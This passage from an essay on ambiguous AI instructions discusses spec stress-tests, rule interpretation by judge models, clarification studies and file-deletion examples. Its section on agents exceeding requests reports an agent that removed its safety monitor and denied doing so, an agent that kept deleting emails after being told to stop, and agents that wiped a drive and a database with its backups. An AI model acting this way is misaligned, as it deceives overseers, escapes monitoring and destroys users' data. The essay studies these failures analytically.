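Such a plan only has to score slightly better than ordinary surgery for the system to choose it. The score is usually close to what people want in clear cases, but in unclear cases it may be much too low or much too high, and a search for the highest score favors plans whose scores are too high. Suppose a system compares 10,000 plans, of which 100 lead to unclear cases, and each of those 100 independently has a 2% chance of outscoring the best clear plan. The chance that the system chooses an unclear plan is then 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%, even though only 1% of the plans are unclear.

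This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what we want once we optimise for it. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), a sequel to Wentworth's essay, uses the law to argue that an approximate account of human values is almost never good enough to optimise.

A commenter on the same article, discussing a planner that has to keep a diamond safe in a vault, argues that a concept needn't cover every case. The planner could leave ambiguous cases undecided and choose only plans whose results clearly count as success. But it would have to recognise which cases are ambiguous. Mirror-imaging a dog is fatal, though moving or rotating it does no harm, and mirror-imaging the diamond makes no difference to its owner. Geometry alone can't explain these differences, so the planner has to know what matters about dogs and diamonds. For the dog, the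 proposal would still work well when ordinary surgery is available, because the planner would lose little by wrongly avoiding some harmless but unusual plans. It is less useful when every available plan does something new.

### Testing rules by comparing interpretations

If several careful readers apply a rule to the same case and reach different answers, the rule may not fully settle that case. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* to test the OpenAI Model Spec, a detailed public document about how OpenAI's models should behave.

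The researchers began with 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had language models write requests in which two of those values conflicted. Filtering left more than 300,000 varied scenarios, and twelve models from four companies answered each one. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), which the researchers used to score all twelve answers. They measured disagreement by calculating the standard deviation of the twelve scores for each of the two values and keeping the larger result. More than 70,000 scenarios produced substantial disagreement among most of the models.

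Three models then judged whether answers from five OpenAI models followed the spec. An answer failed if most of the judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| 1,000 scenarios drawn from | All five answers pass | All five answers fail |
|---|---|---|
| The whole collection | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| Those with high disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| Those with high disagreement among OpenAI's models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

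When Zhang and colleagues sorted scenarios by how much five OpenAI models disagreed, the share in which all five failed rose from 0.7% in low-disagreement scenarios to 9.7% in high-disagreement ones. They reason that if five models answer very differently, at least one answer should comply with a clear and consistent document. When all five fail, the document may therefore be at fault. In one such case, giving the information broke a safety rule, while refusing broke the instruction to "assume best intentions".

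Another explanation is that difficult requests lead all five models to behave badly, and the percentages can't rule this out. Even at the highest level of disagreement, at least one answer passed in about nine cases out of ten. The scenarios also set two values against each other, so they test conflicts between rules more directly than the scope of a single rule.

The judges' disagreements with each other are more like the problem of the bottle's handle. All three had the complete spec and the same 5,000 answers. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. On average, two judges agreed about 72% of the time, compared with about 52% expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa was 0.42.

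In one example, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. The answer was a detailed list of other topics. The judge o3 accepted it because it contained nothing false, but Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because leaving out established theories made the answer less accurate. They disagreed about whether "factual accuracy" includes completeness. Zhang and colleagues checked such cases and found that most came from different interpretations, not oversights.

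Agreement doesn't prove that a rule is clear. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. But the spec tells them to present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion, and it includes a similar example in which the model should help. The models seem to have shared a convention that differed from the written guideline, which sometimes happens with annotators too.

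He and colleagues tested shorter rules. They adapted 56 from Anthropic's constitution for Claude and had five open models judge whether responses in real conversations followed each one. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, one of which required a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of the conversations.

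These figures show more disagreement than a comparison of two judges would, because a single dissenter is enough to count as disagreement. If five judges each independently gave the less common answer 13% of the time, at least one would disagree with the others in just over half of the conversations, but any two would agree in 77% of them.

How judges interpret a rule matters because their verdicts can become training data. In Anthropic's constitutional method, a model chooses which of two responses better follows a principle, and those choices help train the final model. A judge that applies "harm" broadly, to include emotional harm and damage to someone's reputation, can therefore train the final model on a definition that nobody wrote down. The judges He and colleagues tested tended to apply rules broadly, but most applied a rule against offending non-Western cultural traditions narrowly.

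He and his colleagues then tried two remedies borrowed from law. The first was to tell every judge to use the same method of interpretation, such as following the text closely or considering its purpose. This usually reduced disagreement over the five most disputed rules, though some methods didn't help with some rules.

The second remedy was to reword the rules. Here one model, with instructions to use 12 different methods of interpretation, stood in for 12 readers. If a share p of them says that a response complies, the entropy of their answers is

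H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This value is 0 when they all agree and 1 when they split evenly. Another model rewrote each rule to reduce the value, and the researchers tested the rewritten rules on 5,000 new conversations.

| Original requirement | Reworded requirement | Mean entropy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty | "not promote or condone" them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
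| "respect" privacy, property and other rights | "not infringe upon" them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| "minimize overall threats to humanity" | "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" | 0.413 | 0.033 |

The first two rewordings turn a duty into a prohibition. A pasta recipe neither opposes nor condones torture, so it arguably breaks the original rule but clearly follows the new one. The conversations came from ordinary use, and many probably had nothing to do with torture, so much of the improvement may come from the new rules requiring less. Disagreement almost disappeared after the third rewording, though the new wording hardly looks clearer to a human reader. Most of the seven people who reviewed the changes saw no substantial shift in meaning, but He and colleagues warn that greater consistency doesn't guarantee that a rule matches its writer's intention.

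Both studies used models that are now outdated, so the exact rates may not hold today. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which compares the preferences language models state with those their choices reveal, cites Zhang and colleagues' results as a reason to stress-test specifications.

### Three objections

One objection to the comparison with masks is that mask boundaries are arbitrary and values are not. Little depends on whether a dataset counts a handle as part of an object, so its creators can decide either way. But someone who leaves emotional abuse out of a definition of "harm" may be making a moral mistake.

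This may be true, but it doesn't show that the word conveys the right boundary. People can agree about every fact of chimpanzee biology and still disagree about whether "person" should cover chimpanzees. If one answer is better than the other, leaving that answer out of an instruction makes the instruction more dangerous without making it more precise. Mask boundaries aren't always arbitrary either, since a method for correcting depth camera data fails if the mirror's mask includes its frame.

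The objection is stronger against the remedy, because a guideline writer can settle the question of the frame by choosing a rule and telling everyone, but a company can't settle what counts as harm by announcing a definition. The objection also casts doubt on the claim that "harm" leaves more open than "bottle". People care about harm and have discussed many of its difficult cases, so they may agree on more of them than we would expect. The studies of masks and of written rules used cases and measures too different for their results to show which word leaves more open.

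Capable models can often infer the intended extent from context, but only if the context contains the answer. If someone shows a model a photograph of cracked glass in an antique frame and asks what it would cost to replace the mirror, the model should infer that the frame stays. But if people who give the same instruction in the same context are evenly split between two readings, a system that sees nothing else can't be right for more than half of them, however capable it is. More context, such as a user's earlier requests, can help distinguish these people. Yet even with the whole spec and the full exchange, Zhang and colleagues' judges disagreed in more than a quarter of comparisons.

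Developers might instead try to close the gaps with longer rules. Detailed guidelines greatly improved agreement about hate speech, although longer text alone didn't help people outline surgical instruments. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst want dataset creators to specify the problem in a separate phase before collecting any data. The first remedy they recommend for contradictory labels includes updating that specification.

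Each new rule also adds words whose boundaries people can disagree about. OpenAI's rule about regulated advice is much more specific than a general ban on harm, but the judges disagreed about whether it applied to a simplified, educational example of how a bank might assess loan applications. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted the example, while o3 treated it as financial advice that needed a disclaimer.

Legal systems have ways to deal with unclear statutes besides making them longer. He et al. point out that agencies issue more detailed regulations, courts follow earlier decisions, and judges can strike down a law that is too vague. Legislators sometimes leave wording open on purpose because they can't foresee every situation. A longer rule can cover only the cases that someone has thought of. For example, a dog owner who has never heard of molecular handedness couldn't write a rule against mirror-imaging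 the dog.

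## What should an AI system do when an instruction leaves the boundary open?

However carefully developers write their rules, an AI system will sometimes receive an instruction when nobody has decided exactly what it covers. The system can ask the person who gave the instruction, but that takes time and attention, and the person may be away. It can also continue without asking, in several ways.

Suppose someone tells an AI agent, a system that can act on a computer by itself, to "clean up the project folder". Of the folder's 400 files, 120 are temporary files that the computer could recreate, 60 are old versions of documents, and 90 are files that nobody is currently using, including interview recordings that exist nowhere else. The instruction allows at least three readings.

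| Files | Number | Temporary files only | Old versions too | Everything unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary | 120 | delete | delete | delete |
| Old versions | 60 | keep | delete | delete |
| Other unused files | 90 | keep | keep | delete |
| In use | 130 | keep | keep | keep |

All three readings treat 250 of the files the same way, so the agent only has to worry about the other 150.

### The action can settle the extent

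Someone who selects a man in a photograph to brighten his jacket wants a mask that stops at his shoes. Another user who wants to delete the same man needs his shadow removed too, along with his reflection if he is standing in front of a mirror. Neither user thinks the shadow is part of the man, but the deletion has to extend beyond him to look right.

If a tool removes an object from a photo by filling in only the pixels inside a mask, it will leave the object's shadow behind unless the user marks that too. In 2024, researchers at Google described ObjectDrop, a model that needs a mask of only the object to remove it along with its shadow and reflections. They photographed real scenes before and after taking away one object, changing as little else as possible, and trained the model to turn the first picture into the second. The second photograph shows what disappears along with the object,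 so they didn't need a rule about shadows.

This method still involves a decision about extent. When someone lifts a vase off a dusty table, its shadow vanishes, but the ring it left in the dust stays. A model that learned from such pairs would probably erase a walker's shadow from a beach and leave the footprints. That is wrong for a user who wants the beach to look as if nobody had been there.

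The action also affects which files count as part of a folder. An agent backing up the project should copy all 400 files, since an unnecessary copy does little harm. If it is sending the project to a client, it should leave out the temporary files and probably the old drafts. An instruction to "clean up" the project is less clear, because people use the phrase to mean either deleting things or putting them in order.

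### Inferring a purpose or following a convention

If the user has just complained that the disk is full, they probably mean the temporary files and anything large. If a new colleague starts on Monday, they more likely mean the old versions, because the colleague might open the wrong one. An agent that uses this context can avoid asking the user a question with an obvious answer.

But a purpose may not settle what to do with every file. The recordings may take up more space than all the temporary files, which is a reason to delete them if the disk is full, but there is no other copy. The agent can also be wrong about the purpose, and the user may not find out until a file is missing.

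Following a convention is more predictable. Programmers use the command "make clean" to delete the files created by building a program. The GNU Project's coding standards define four versions of this command, from "mostlyclean" to "maintainer-clean", so programmers can choose by name how much to delete. An agent working for programmers could reasonably delete the 120 temporary files and stop there. But a photographer has probably never heard of the command and may have meant the old drafts.

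The agent may also remember what this user wanted last time. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German technology site, reports that OpenAI, in the October 2026 version of its Model Spec, tells its models not to store a request made in one situation as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one. This seems right for deletions, since someone who threw out the drafts of a finished project may still need the drafts of a current one.

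### Doing only what every reading includes

If the agent deletes only the 120 temporary files, it makes no mistake under any of the three readings. A user who also wanted the old versions deleted can say so, which takes a minute.

This option can also leave the agent with nothing to do. The user may have wanted the old versions deleted instead of the temporary files, or may have wanted everything sorted into subfolders and nothing deleted. If the agent takes those readings seriously, it will find no deletion that fits all of them.

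Sometimes a wider reading is safer than the narrowest one. Suppose the instruction is "take out anything confidential before you send the folder to the client". Under the narrowest reading, the agent might send a contract that the user meant to keep private. The agent should take out everything that any reasonable reading of "confidential" covers and tell the user what it held back, because the user can send a missing file later but can't undo a leak.

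Covering every reading is also usually safe when someone only wants information, because an unneeded paragraph wastes only some of the reader's time. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the October version, summarises OpenAI's advice on ambiguous questions as covering all the bases where possible. The approach is less safe for actions such as deleting files, since an unneeded deletion may lose the only copy of an interview.

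### Stating a choice or showing the alternatives

The agent could pick the middle reading, delete 180 files and report, "I deleted the temporary files and the old versions, and kept everything else." The user gets a finished job and can see what the agent assumed. But if the files can't be recovered, the user learns of any wrong assumption too late to correct it.

It helps more if the agent moves the doubtful files to an archive folder instead of deleting them. But moving files within the same disk frees no space, and a program that reads a file from its old location may stop working.

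The report also has to include the assumption that the user might dispute. For example, "I counted every draft before the signed contract as an old version" lets a user who still needs those drafts object, while "I assumed you wanted a tidier folder" is too general to help.

The agent can avoid committing to one interpretation by showing the user several. It could list the files in three groups, with their sizes, and let the user choose, just as Meta's SAM returns three masks for one click. People can often recognise the extent they want even if they couldn't have described it beforehand. But 150 file names take much longer to check than three masks, so few people will read them with care, and a user who approves the list unread may lose the recordings anyway. Like asking, this option also requires someone to be there to choose.

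For this folder, a mixture looks better than any single option. The agent could delete the temporary files, move the old versions to an archive, and leave the other 90 files alone but list them in its report. A user who meant the first reading can move the old versions back, and one who meant the third need only give one more instruction. The plan still depends on the agent correctly identifying the temporary files.

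### Research agents that don't notice the gap

None of these options helps if the agent doesn't notice that the instruction leaves something open. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this with deep research agents, which search for sources over many steps and then write a long answer.

In a study of what people leave out, three junior researchers provided two weeks of queries, rewording each one until they were satisfied with the answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final query contained information missing from the first. The most common addition, in 45% of the 176, was a limit on the scope, such as a period, place or population. Others were technical terms and preferences about the answer.

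Wen and colleagues then removed such details from complete queries in three existing benchmarks, producing 1,922 incomplete versions. They gave these to three agents without hinting that anything might be missing, and sorted the responses by whether the agent asked the user for clarification, stated an assumption and went ahead, or showed no sign of noticing. A language model did most of the sorting, and it agreed closely with the researchers on a sample of 192 responses (a kappa of 0.92).

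The table shows the results for queries that had lost all three kinds of detail. Each range covers the three benchmarks.

| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Didn't notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.2–1.0% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2.0% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

When only the scope was missing, the agents almost never asked for clarification. DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch never asked, and GPT-5.4 asked in at most 1.7% of its runs on any benchmark.

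Another model scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how well it met the needs expressed in the full query. These are the averages for ResearchQA, the benchmark where scores fell most.

| Agent | Complete query | Scope removed | All details removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.33 |

Removing the scope lowered these averages by about a fifth to a quarter, although the columns aren't perfectly comparable because some queries had no limit to remove. On ScholarQA-Bench, another benchmark, removing the scope made no statistically significant difference for two of the three agents.

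How much a missing limit matters depends on the question. One query was about an inhaled drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery. Without the mention of surgery, DR Tulu wrote largely about people coughing up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Another query was about how a drug works in moderate-to-severe eczema. Without "moderate-to-severe", DR Tulu still received a full score because its answer covered severe cases.

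A reader would have trouble detecting such a shift by checking the references, because an answer about the wrong kind of bleeding can be as well supported as one about the right kind. The share of citations that supported the claims attached to them didn't fall significantly, even when all the details were missing.

In three of the four conditions, answers lost more quality when the agent had stated an assumption than when it hadn't noticed a gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice mainly the serious gaps and fill the minor ones correctly without noticing them. In that case, answers with stated assumptions would be worse even if stating them did no harm. The scores also leave out the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that the user can correct it. A fairer test would give an agent the same incomplete query with and without an instruction to state its assumptions,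 and score the answers after the user had replied.

Covering several readings didn't always help either. When the researchers replaced the name of a species with "a fungus", DR Tulu discussed two kinds of fungal structure, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. Much of its answer covered something the user hadn't asked about.

The rates may differ for the products most people use. Wen and colleagues left out commercial research systems that hide their search steps, and two of their three agents run on fairly small models. Nobody replied to the agents' questions, so the study doesn't show how much asking more often would have improved the answers.

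### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the October version, calls for models that "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive". In *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI treats faithfulness to human intent as the foundation of the new document. A model should grasp what people want instead of following their words literally.

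OpenAI also limits how far a model may take this, warning in a passage Mowshowitz quotes against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that the user may regret it, but it shouldn't treat the decision it predicts as already made. By the same reasoning, an agent that expects the user to be glad to lose the 90 unused files doesn't yet have permission to delete them.

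OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, from March 2026, says agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects. According to KIberblick, the October version adds that when something is unclear, sensitive or expensive, a model should disclose its assumption or ask. In OpenAI's example, an agent that automatically pays bills checks with the user if the bank details have changed.

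Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases. The bank example seems open to this criticism, since changed bank details are a familiar sign of fraud. An old recording in a project folder has no such clear warning sign.

In the previous version of the spec, OpenAI (2025) asked for extra care with steps that are hard to reverse, such as deleting a file. Each rule in the spec has a level of authority, and nobody outside OpenAI can override a rule at the highest level, root. In October, OpenAI moved its rule on controlling and communicating side effects from root to user level, so a user can now explicitly waive it. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but notes that an AI model judged that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. Under a new root-level rule, models must treat side effects as real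 unless someone explicitly says otherwise, even if the task looks like a test. An agent that suspects the project folder is only part of an evaluation should therefore be just as careful with the recordings.

Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, the model should interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who wants an essay to flow better, for example, probably doesn't want its content changed. If Claude notices other bugs while fixing the one a user asked about, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. For the folder, this would mean mentioning the unused recordings and leaving them where they are.

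Anthropic also recognises that waiting for a person can hold up a long task. It asks Claude to look for ways to avoid this, such as asking a question while it keeps working, or making its choices clear and reversible. It advises particular caution before a destructive step, when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay.

The two companies therefore give much the same advice about the folder, and neither would want an agent to delete all 270 unused files without saying anything. They differ more in how they expect a model to reach that decision. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as a set of principles and rules of action, in contrast to Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. For instance, OpenAI specifies that a preference the model has inferred from context can never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority. Anthropic gives more of its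 guidance as reasons for Claude to weigh. Ranking instructions by authority makes it easier to check in advance which one should take priority, but it can't decide between two readings of the same instruction, because both have the same authority.

As Constantin reports, OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the spec.

### When agents do more than the user asked

An agent that deletes too much may have misread the scope of the instruction, or it may have understood the scope and made a mistake in carrying the instruction out. A list of the files it meant to delete would show which happened. The agent misread the scope if the user would have objected to the list, and it made an execution error if the list was fine but it deleted something else. This resembles the difference in mask annotation between disagreeing about an object's extent and drawing its outline imprecisely.

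In late 2025, a user of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, reported that its agent had wiped an entire drive. The user had apparently asked it to clear the project's cache, a store of temporary files. According to the agent, its delete command had pointed to the top level of the drive instead of the project folder. Models' explanations of their own mistakes aren't always reliable, but if this one is right, the agent understood which files the user meant and made an error in deleting them, so asking what "cache" covered wouldn't have prevented the loss.

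A case from October 2026 looks more like an agent misreading the scope of an instruction. Constantin notes that OpenAI reported an agent had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. According to OpenAI, the agent had treated a routine instruction as permission to weaken its monitoring. Nothing suggests that it removed the monitor through a slip such as a mistyped path.

OpenAI separated these failures in the previous version of the spec. Its example of a misunderstood task was an assistant that deletes all the files when told to "clean up my desktop", and its examples of execution errors included giving the wrong dose of a medicine. The October version puts both under failures that originate with the model. Mowshowitz would prefer to keep the distinction, and the drive deletion is a good reason to, because the two failures need different remedies. A clarifying question can correct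 a misread scope, while preventing an execution error takes something like checking the exact path before running the command.

Some failures fit neither description. In *Ensuring proper AI security controls*, a programmer's account of building a personal assistant, Lambert (2026) recalls that an agent belonging to Summer Yue, who works on AI at Meta, began deleting her emails in bulk and carried on after she told it to stop, which no reasonable reading of "stop" allows. Lambert also mentions a company founder whose coding agent deleted the company's main database and all its backups with a single command. Before an agent treats a deletion as reversible because backups exist, it should check that the same command can't delete the backups too.

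Lambert concludes that a model shouldn't be its own safeguard, and puts the controls in the software around it. A written instruction competes with everything the model learned in training, and it may be lost when the software shortens a long conversation. Software that confined the agent to the project folder would have protected the rest of the user's drive. It wouldn't protect the interview recordings, because they are inside the folder the agent has permission to clean up.

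## When should an AI system ask for clarification?

An agent could protect the interview recordings by asking the user a question where software limits can't protect them, but asking takes the user's time. The agent should ask when the burden of the question is smaller than the expected loss from the best action it could take without asking.

### Two readings of one instruction

Suppose a user tells an agent to "delete the old photos". The agent estimates an 80% chance that the user means only the photos in one folder, and a 20% chance that the user means the backups of those photos too. On a single scale of money and annoyance, the loss would be 500 from wrongly deleting the backups, 5 from wrongly leaving them, and 2 from asking.

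The expected loss of an action is the loss from a mistake multiplied by the probability of that mistake. The last column of the table shows the result if leaving unwanted backups causes a loss of 50 instead of 5, perhaps because the photos are private and other people can open the backup drive.

| Action | Leaving backups costs 5 | Leaving backups costs 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the folder's photos and the backups | 0.8 × 500 = 400 | 0.8 × 500 = 400 |
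| Delete only the folder's photos | 0.2 × 5 = 1 | 0.2 × 50 = 10 |
| Ask first | 2 | 2 |

In the first case, the agent should delete only the folder's photos and tell the user that it kept the backups. In the second, it should ask.

The agent is 80% sure of the same reading in both cases, so its confidence alone can't determine whether it should ask. Let p be the probability that the user means the backups too, and count asking as a loss of 2. If wrongly leaving the backups is a loss of 5, deleting only the folder's photos is better than asking when 5p is below 2, or p is below 40%. If wrongly leaving them is a loss of 50, p has to be below 4%. Wrongly deleting the backups is a loss of 500, so deleting them without asking is better only when 500(1 − p) is below 2, or p is above 99.6%.

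A clarifying question is more useful when one answer covers many objects. Suppose a user wants a mirror cut out of a photograph and is equally likely to want the frame included or left out. If a wrong choice takes 1 unit of effort to fix, guessing has an expected loss of 0.5 units, so the agent shouldn't ask a question that takes 2 units. But if a shop wants the same thing done to 1,000 catalogue photographs, guessing has an expected loss of 500 units, and the agent should ask before it starts.

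### Wrong answers and wrong probabilities

The example has so far assumed that the user's answer is always right, but a user in a hurry may misread the question. Suppose leaving unwanted backups in place causes a loss of 50 and 10% of answers are wrong. The user will then say "the backups too" 26% of the time, 18% because they mean it and 8% by mistake. After that answer, the agent should assign a probability of 18/26, or 69%, that the user means it. Deleting the backups would still have an expected loss of 154, compared with 35 for keeping them.

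The agent should therefore keep the backups whatever the user says, so there is no point in asking. With these losses, asking is worthwhile only if fewer than about 2% of answers are wrong.

Few users would put up with an agent that asked a question and ignored the answer, so it is better to make mistakes less harmful. If the agent moves the backups to a bin from which the user can recover them for a month, the loss from a wrong deletion might be 20 instead of 500. Asking and following the answer then has an expected loss of 4.6, even if 10% of answers are wrong, compared with 10 for deleting only the folder's photos. The agent can also list exactly what it is about to delete, so that the user is less likely to misread the question.

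The agent's probabilities can also be wrong. If leaving the backups carries a loss of 5 and the true chance that the user wants them gone is 35% instead of 20%, the agent's choice is still the best one. Being too confident that the user wants them deleted does far more damage. An agent that is 99.9% sure the user means the backups too will delete them without asking, and it will estimate the expected loss at 0.5. If users who give such an instruction mean the backups only 95% of the time, the true expected loss is 25.

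The agent's list may also omit the right reading. "The old photos" could mean scanned prints of the user's grandparents, regardless of the dates on the files. The agent could not discover this through any calculation with the other two readings.

### Letting a model do the calculation

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn the rule into a procedure for language models. They define the value of a question q as

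VoI(q) = Σ p(y) · V(b_y) − V(b)

Here b stands for the agent's current beliefs about what the user wants, and V(b) is the expected value of the best action given those beliefs. The sum runs over the possible answers y, each with probability p(y), and b_y stands for the agent's beliefs after hearing y. The agent picks the question with the highest value and asks it if that value outweighs the burden of asking.

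When the penalty for leaving the backups is 50, V(b) is −10. A reliable answer raises the expected value to 0, so the question is worth 10, more than the penalty of 2 for asking it. If 10% of answers are wrong, the best action is the same after either answer, so the question is worth 0.

In this method, a language model estimates how likely each possible intention is, predicts how a user with each intention would answer a question, and then estimates the likelihoods again as if it had heard that answer. Dong and colleagues tested it with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing animals, diagnosing diseases, recommending flights and shopping online. They compared it with asking a fixed number of questions and with asking until the model's confidence passed a threshold. The method matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

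One test mixed animals with diagnoses, and a correct diagnosis counted ten times as much as a correct animal. These are some of Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores, after subtracting the penalty for the questions it asked.

| Cost per question | Value-of-information method | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never asking) |

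With accurate probabilities, the rule should never do worse on average than not asking at all. It did worse when the penalty for asking was 0.20, presumably because the model overestimated the value of the answers. The models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases. The calculation also covers only the next question, so the rule stops asking when no single question is worthwhile, even if two together would be.

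### How often people ask

Madureira and Schlangen (2023), in *Instruction Clarification Requests in Multimodal Collaborative Dialogue Games*, counted how often people ask about instructions in CoDraw, a drawing game. One player describes a clip-art scene, and another, who can't see it, tries to rebuild it. In 9,993 games, 8,807 of the second player's messages, or 11%, asked for clarification of an instruction. Games averaged 0.88 such messages, but 59% had none, and the rest averaged 2.17.

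The most common questions were about the size, position and direction of the pictures. *Are you telling me to put glasses on the dog?* (2023), a later study of the same games, reports that players usually asked right after the unclear instruction and got a reply in the next turn.

Madureira and Schlangen assume that the two players try to keep their combined effort low. The person giving instructions can reasonably leave out a detail if describing it would take more effort than answering a question about it. On this view, an incomplete instruction isn't necessarily careless, and asking an occasional question is part of dividing the work efficiently.

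An AI system shouldn't simply copy the 11% rate, because people ask for clarification more often in some tasks than in others. Madureira and Schlangen cite two labellings of conversations from a Minecraft building game, in which 26% and 19% of utterances were labelled as requests for clarification. Both cover the same collection of games, so part of the difference presumably comes from what each team counted as a request.

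They also cite work by Benotti and Blackburn on 15 conversations in which people asked about instructions unusually often. One of the six possible reasons for this was that some actions were irreversible, so people needed to be more certain before acting. This fits the decision rule. In CoDraw, by contrast, a misplaced tree lowers the score by a few points at most.

### What a deployed agent does

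Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has data on how Claude Code, the company's coding agent, behaved with users in late 2025 and early 2026. In 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

Claude sorted the reasons for these stops. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Another 21% of stops were to collect test results or other diagnostic information, 13% to clarify a vague or incomplete request, 12% to get a password or other access, and 11% to get approval before acting. When users interrupted, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. A timely question might have prevented some of those interruptions.

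The data don't show whether Claude Code asked at the right moments. Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may have been unnecessary and that product features may have affected when it stopped. Complexity is also different from ambiguity. "Delete the old photos" is a simple request, but it's unclear which photos count as old.

In a separate sample of about a million actions by agents using Anthropic's models, Claude judged only 0.8% to be irreversible. If that is right, an agent can usually act, state its assumption and let the user correct it. But that is the rate per action, and a long task with hundreds of actions could easily include one the user can't undo.

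### Asking too much and too little

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents ask for clarification when they need it. They removed details from long tasks that agents could already do, creating 285 incomplete versions, and ran each version several times to see how the missing details affected the results. The agents always failed on some versions, had varying results on others, and could work out the missing details themselves on others. They could question a simulated user, a language model that knew the missing details and answered only questions about them.

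This table shows the share of runs in which each agent asked at least one question.

| Model | Using online tools | Office work | Repairing code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

Pu and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 asks too many questions and the Gemini models ask too few. A language model reviewed the runs that contained questions and found excessive asking in 38% of those by GPT-5.2, compared with 8% and 12% for the two Gemini models. GPT-5.2 also improved less per question than any other model on the tasks with online tools.

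GPT-5.2 gained the most from asking when it repaired code. The share of tasks it solved in at least one of three attempts rose from 69% to 91%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely asked, stayed at 79%. We can't say that GPT-5.2 asked too often without assigning a value to the user's time, which Pu and colleagues leave to future work. If a question takes a minute and a failed repair wastes an afternoon, asking often looks sensible.

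The researchers also varied what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about how busy the user was. The gains here are in a score that gives credit for partly completed tasks.

| What the agent read about the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting in a live session to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |
| Busy with other tasks but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 points |
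| Very busy, interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |

The model adjusted to the burden of asking without any calculation. Its extra questions also helped less and less. Going from 124 questions to 186 added 6.6 points, while another 80 added only 2.3.

All five models date from late 2025, so newer ones may ask for clarification at different rates. *LHAW* also covers only requests with missing information. Pu and colleagues deliberately left out those with several valid interpretations, such as an instruction to cut out "the mirror".

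### Ambiguous information and missing information

In *AM-BENCH* (October 2026), Huang, Li and colleagues compare the two directly. They wrote six incomplete versions of each of 48 computer tasks, making the goal, context or constraints either ambiguous or missing. They then ran five models in four harnesses, the programs that manage a model's tools and what it sees. They ran every combination three times, including those with the complete instructions, for a total of 20,160 runs.

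An agent completed a task if it did the required work, and succeeded if it also respected all the constraints. With complete instructions, agents completed 77% of tasks and succeeded in 76.5%.

| What was unclear | Asked | Completed | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.9% | 25.0% |
| Goal, missing | 31.8% | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| Context, ambiguous | 11.7% | 30.4% | 27.8% |
| Context, missing | 15.6% | 21.0% | 19.4% |
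| Constraints, ambiguous | 5.8% | 72.3% | 33.7% |
| Constraints, missing | 4.9% | 77.5% | 0.0% |

Agents asked about a missing goal more than twice as often as about an ambiguous one. An ambiguous goal gives the agent something to act on, so the agent may never notice that the goal can be read another way. Similarly, when Pu and colleagues replaced a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" instead of deleting it, agents often made a wrong assumption with confidence.

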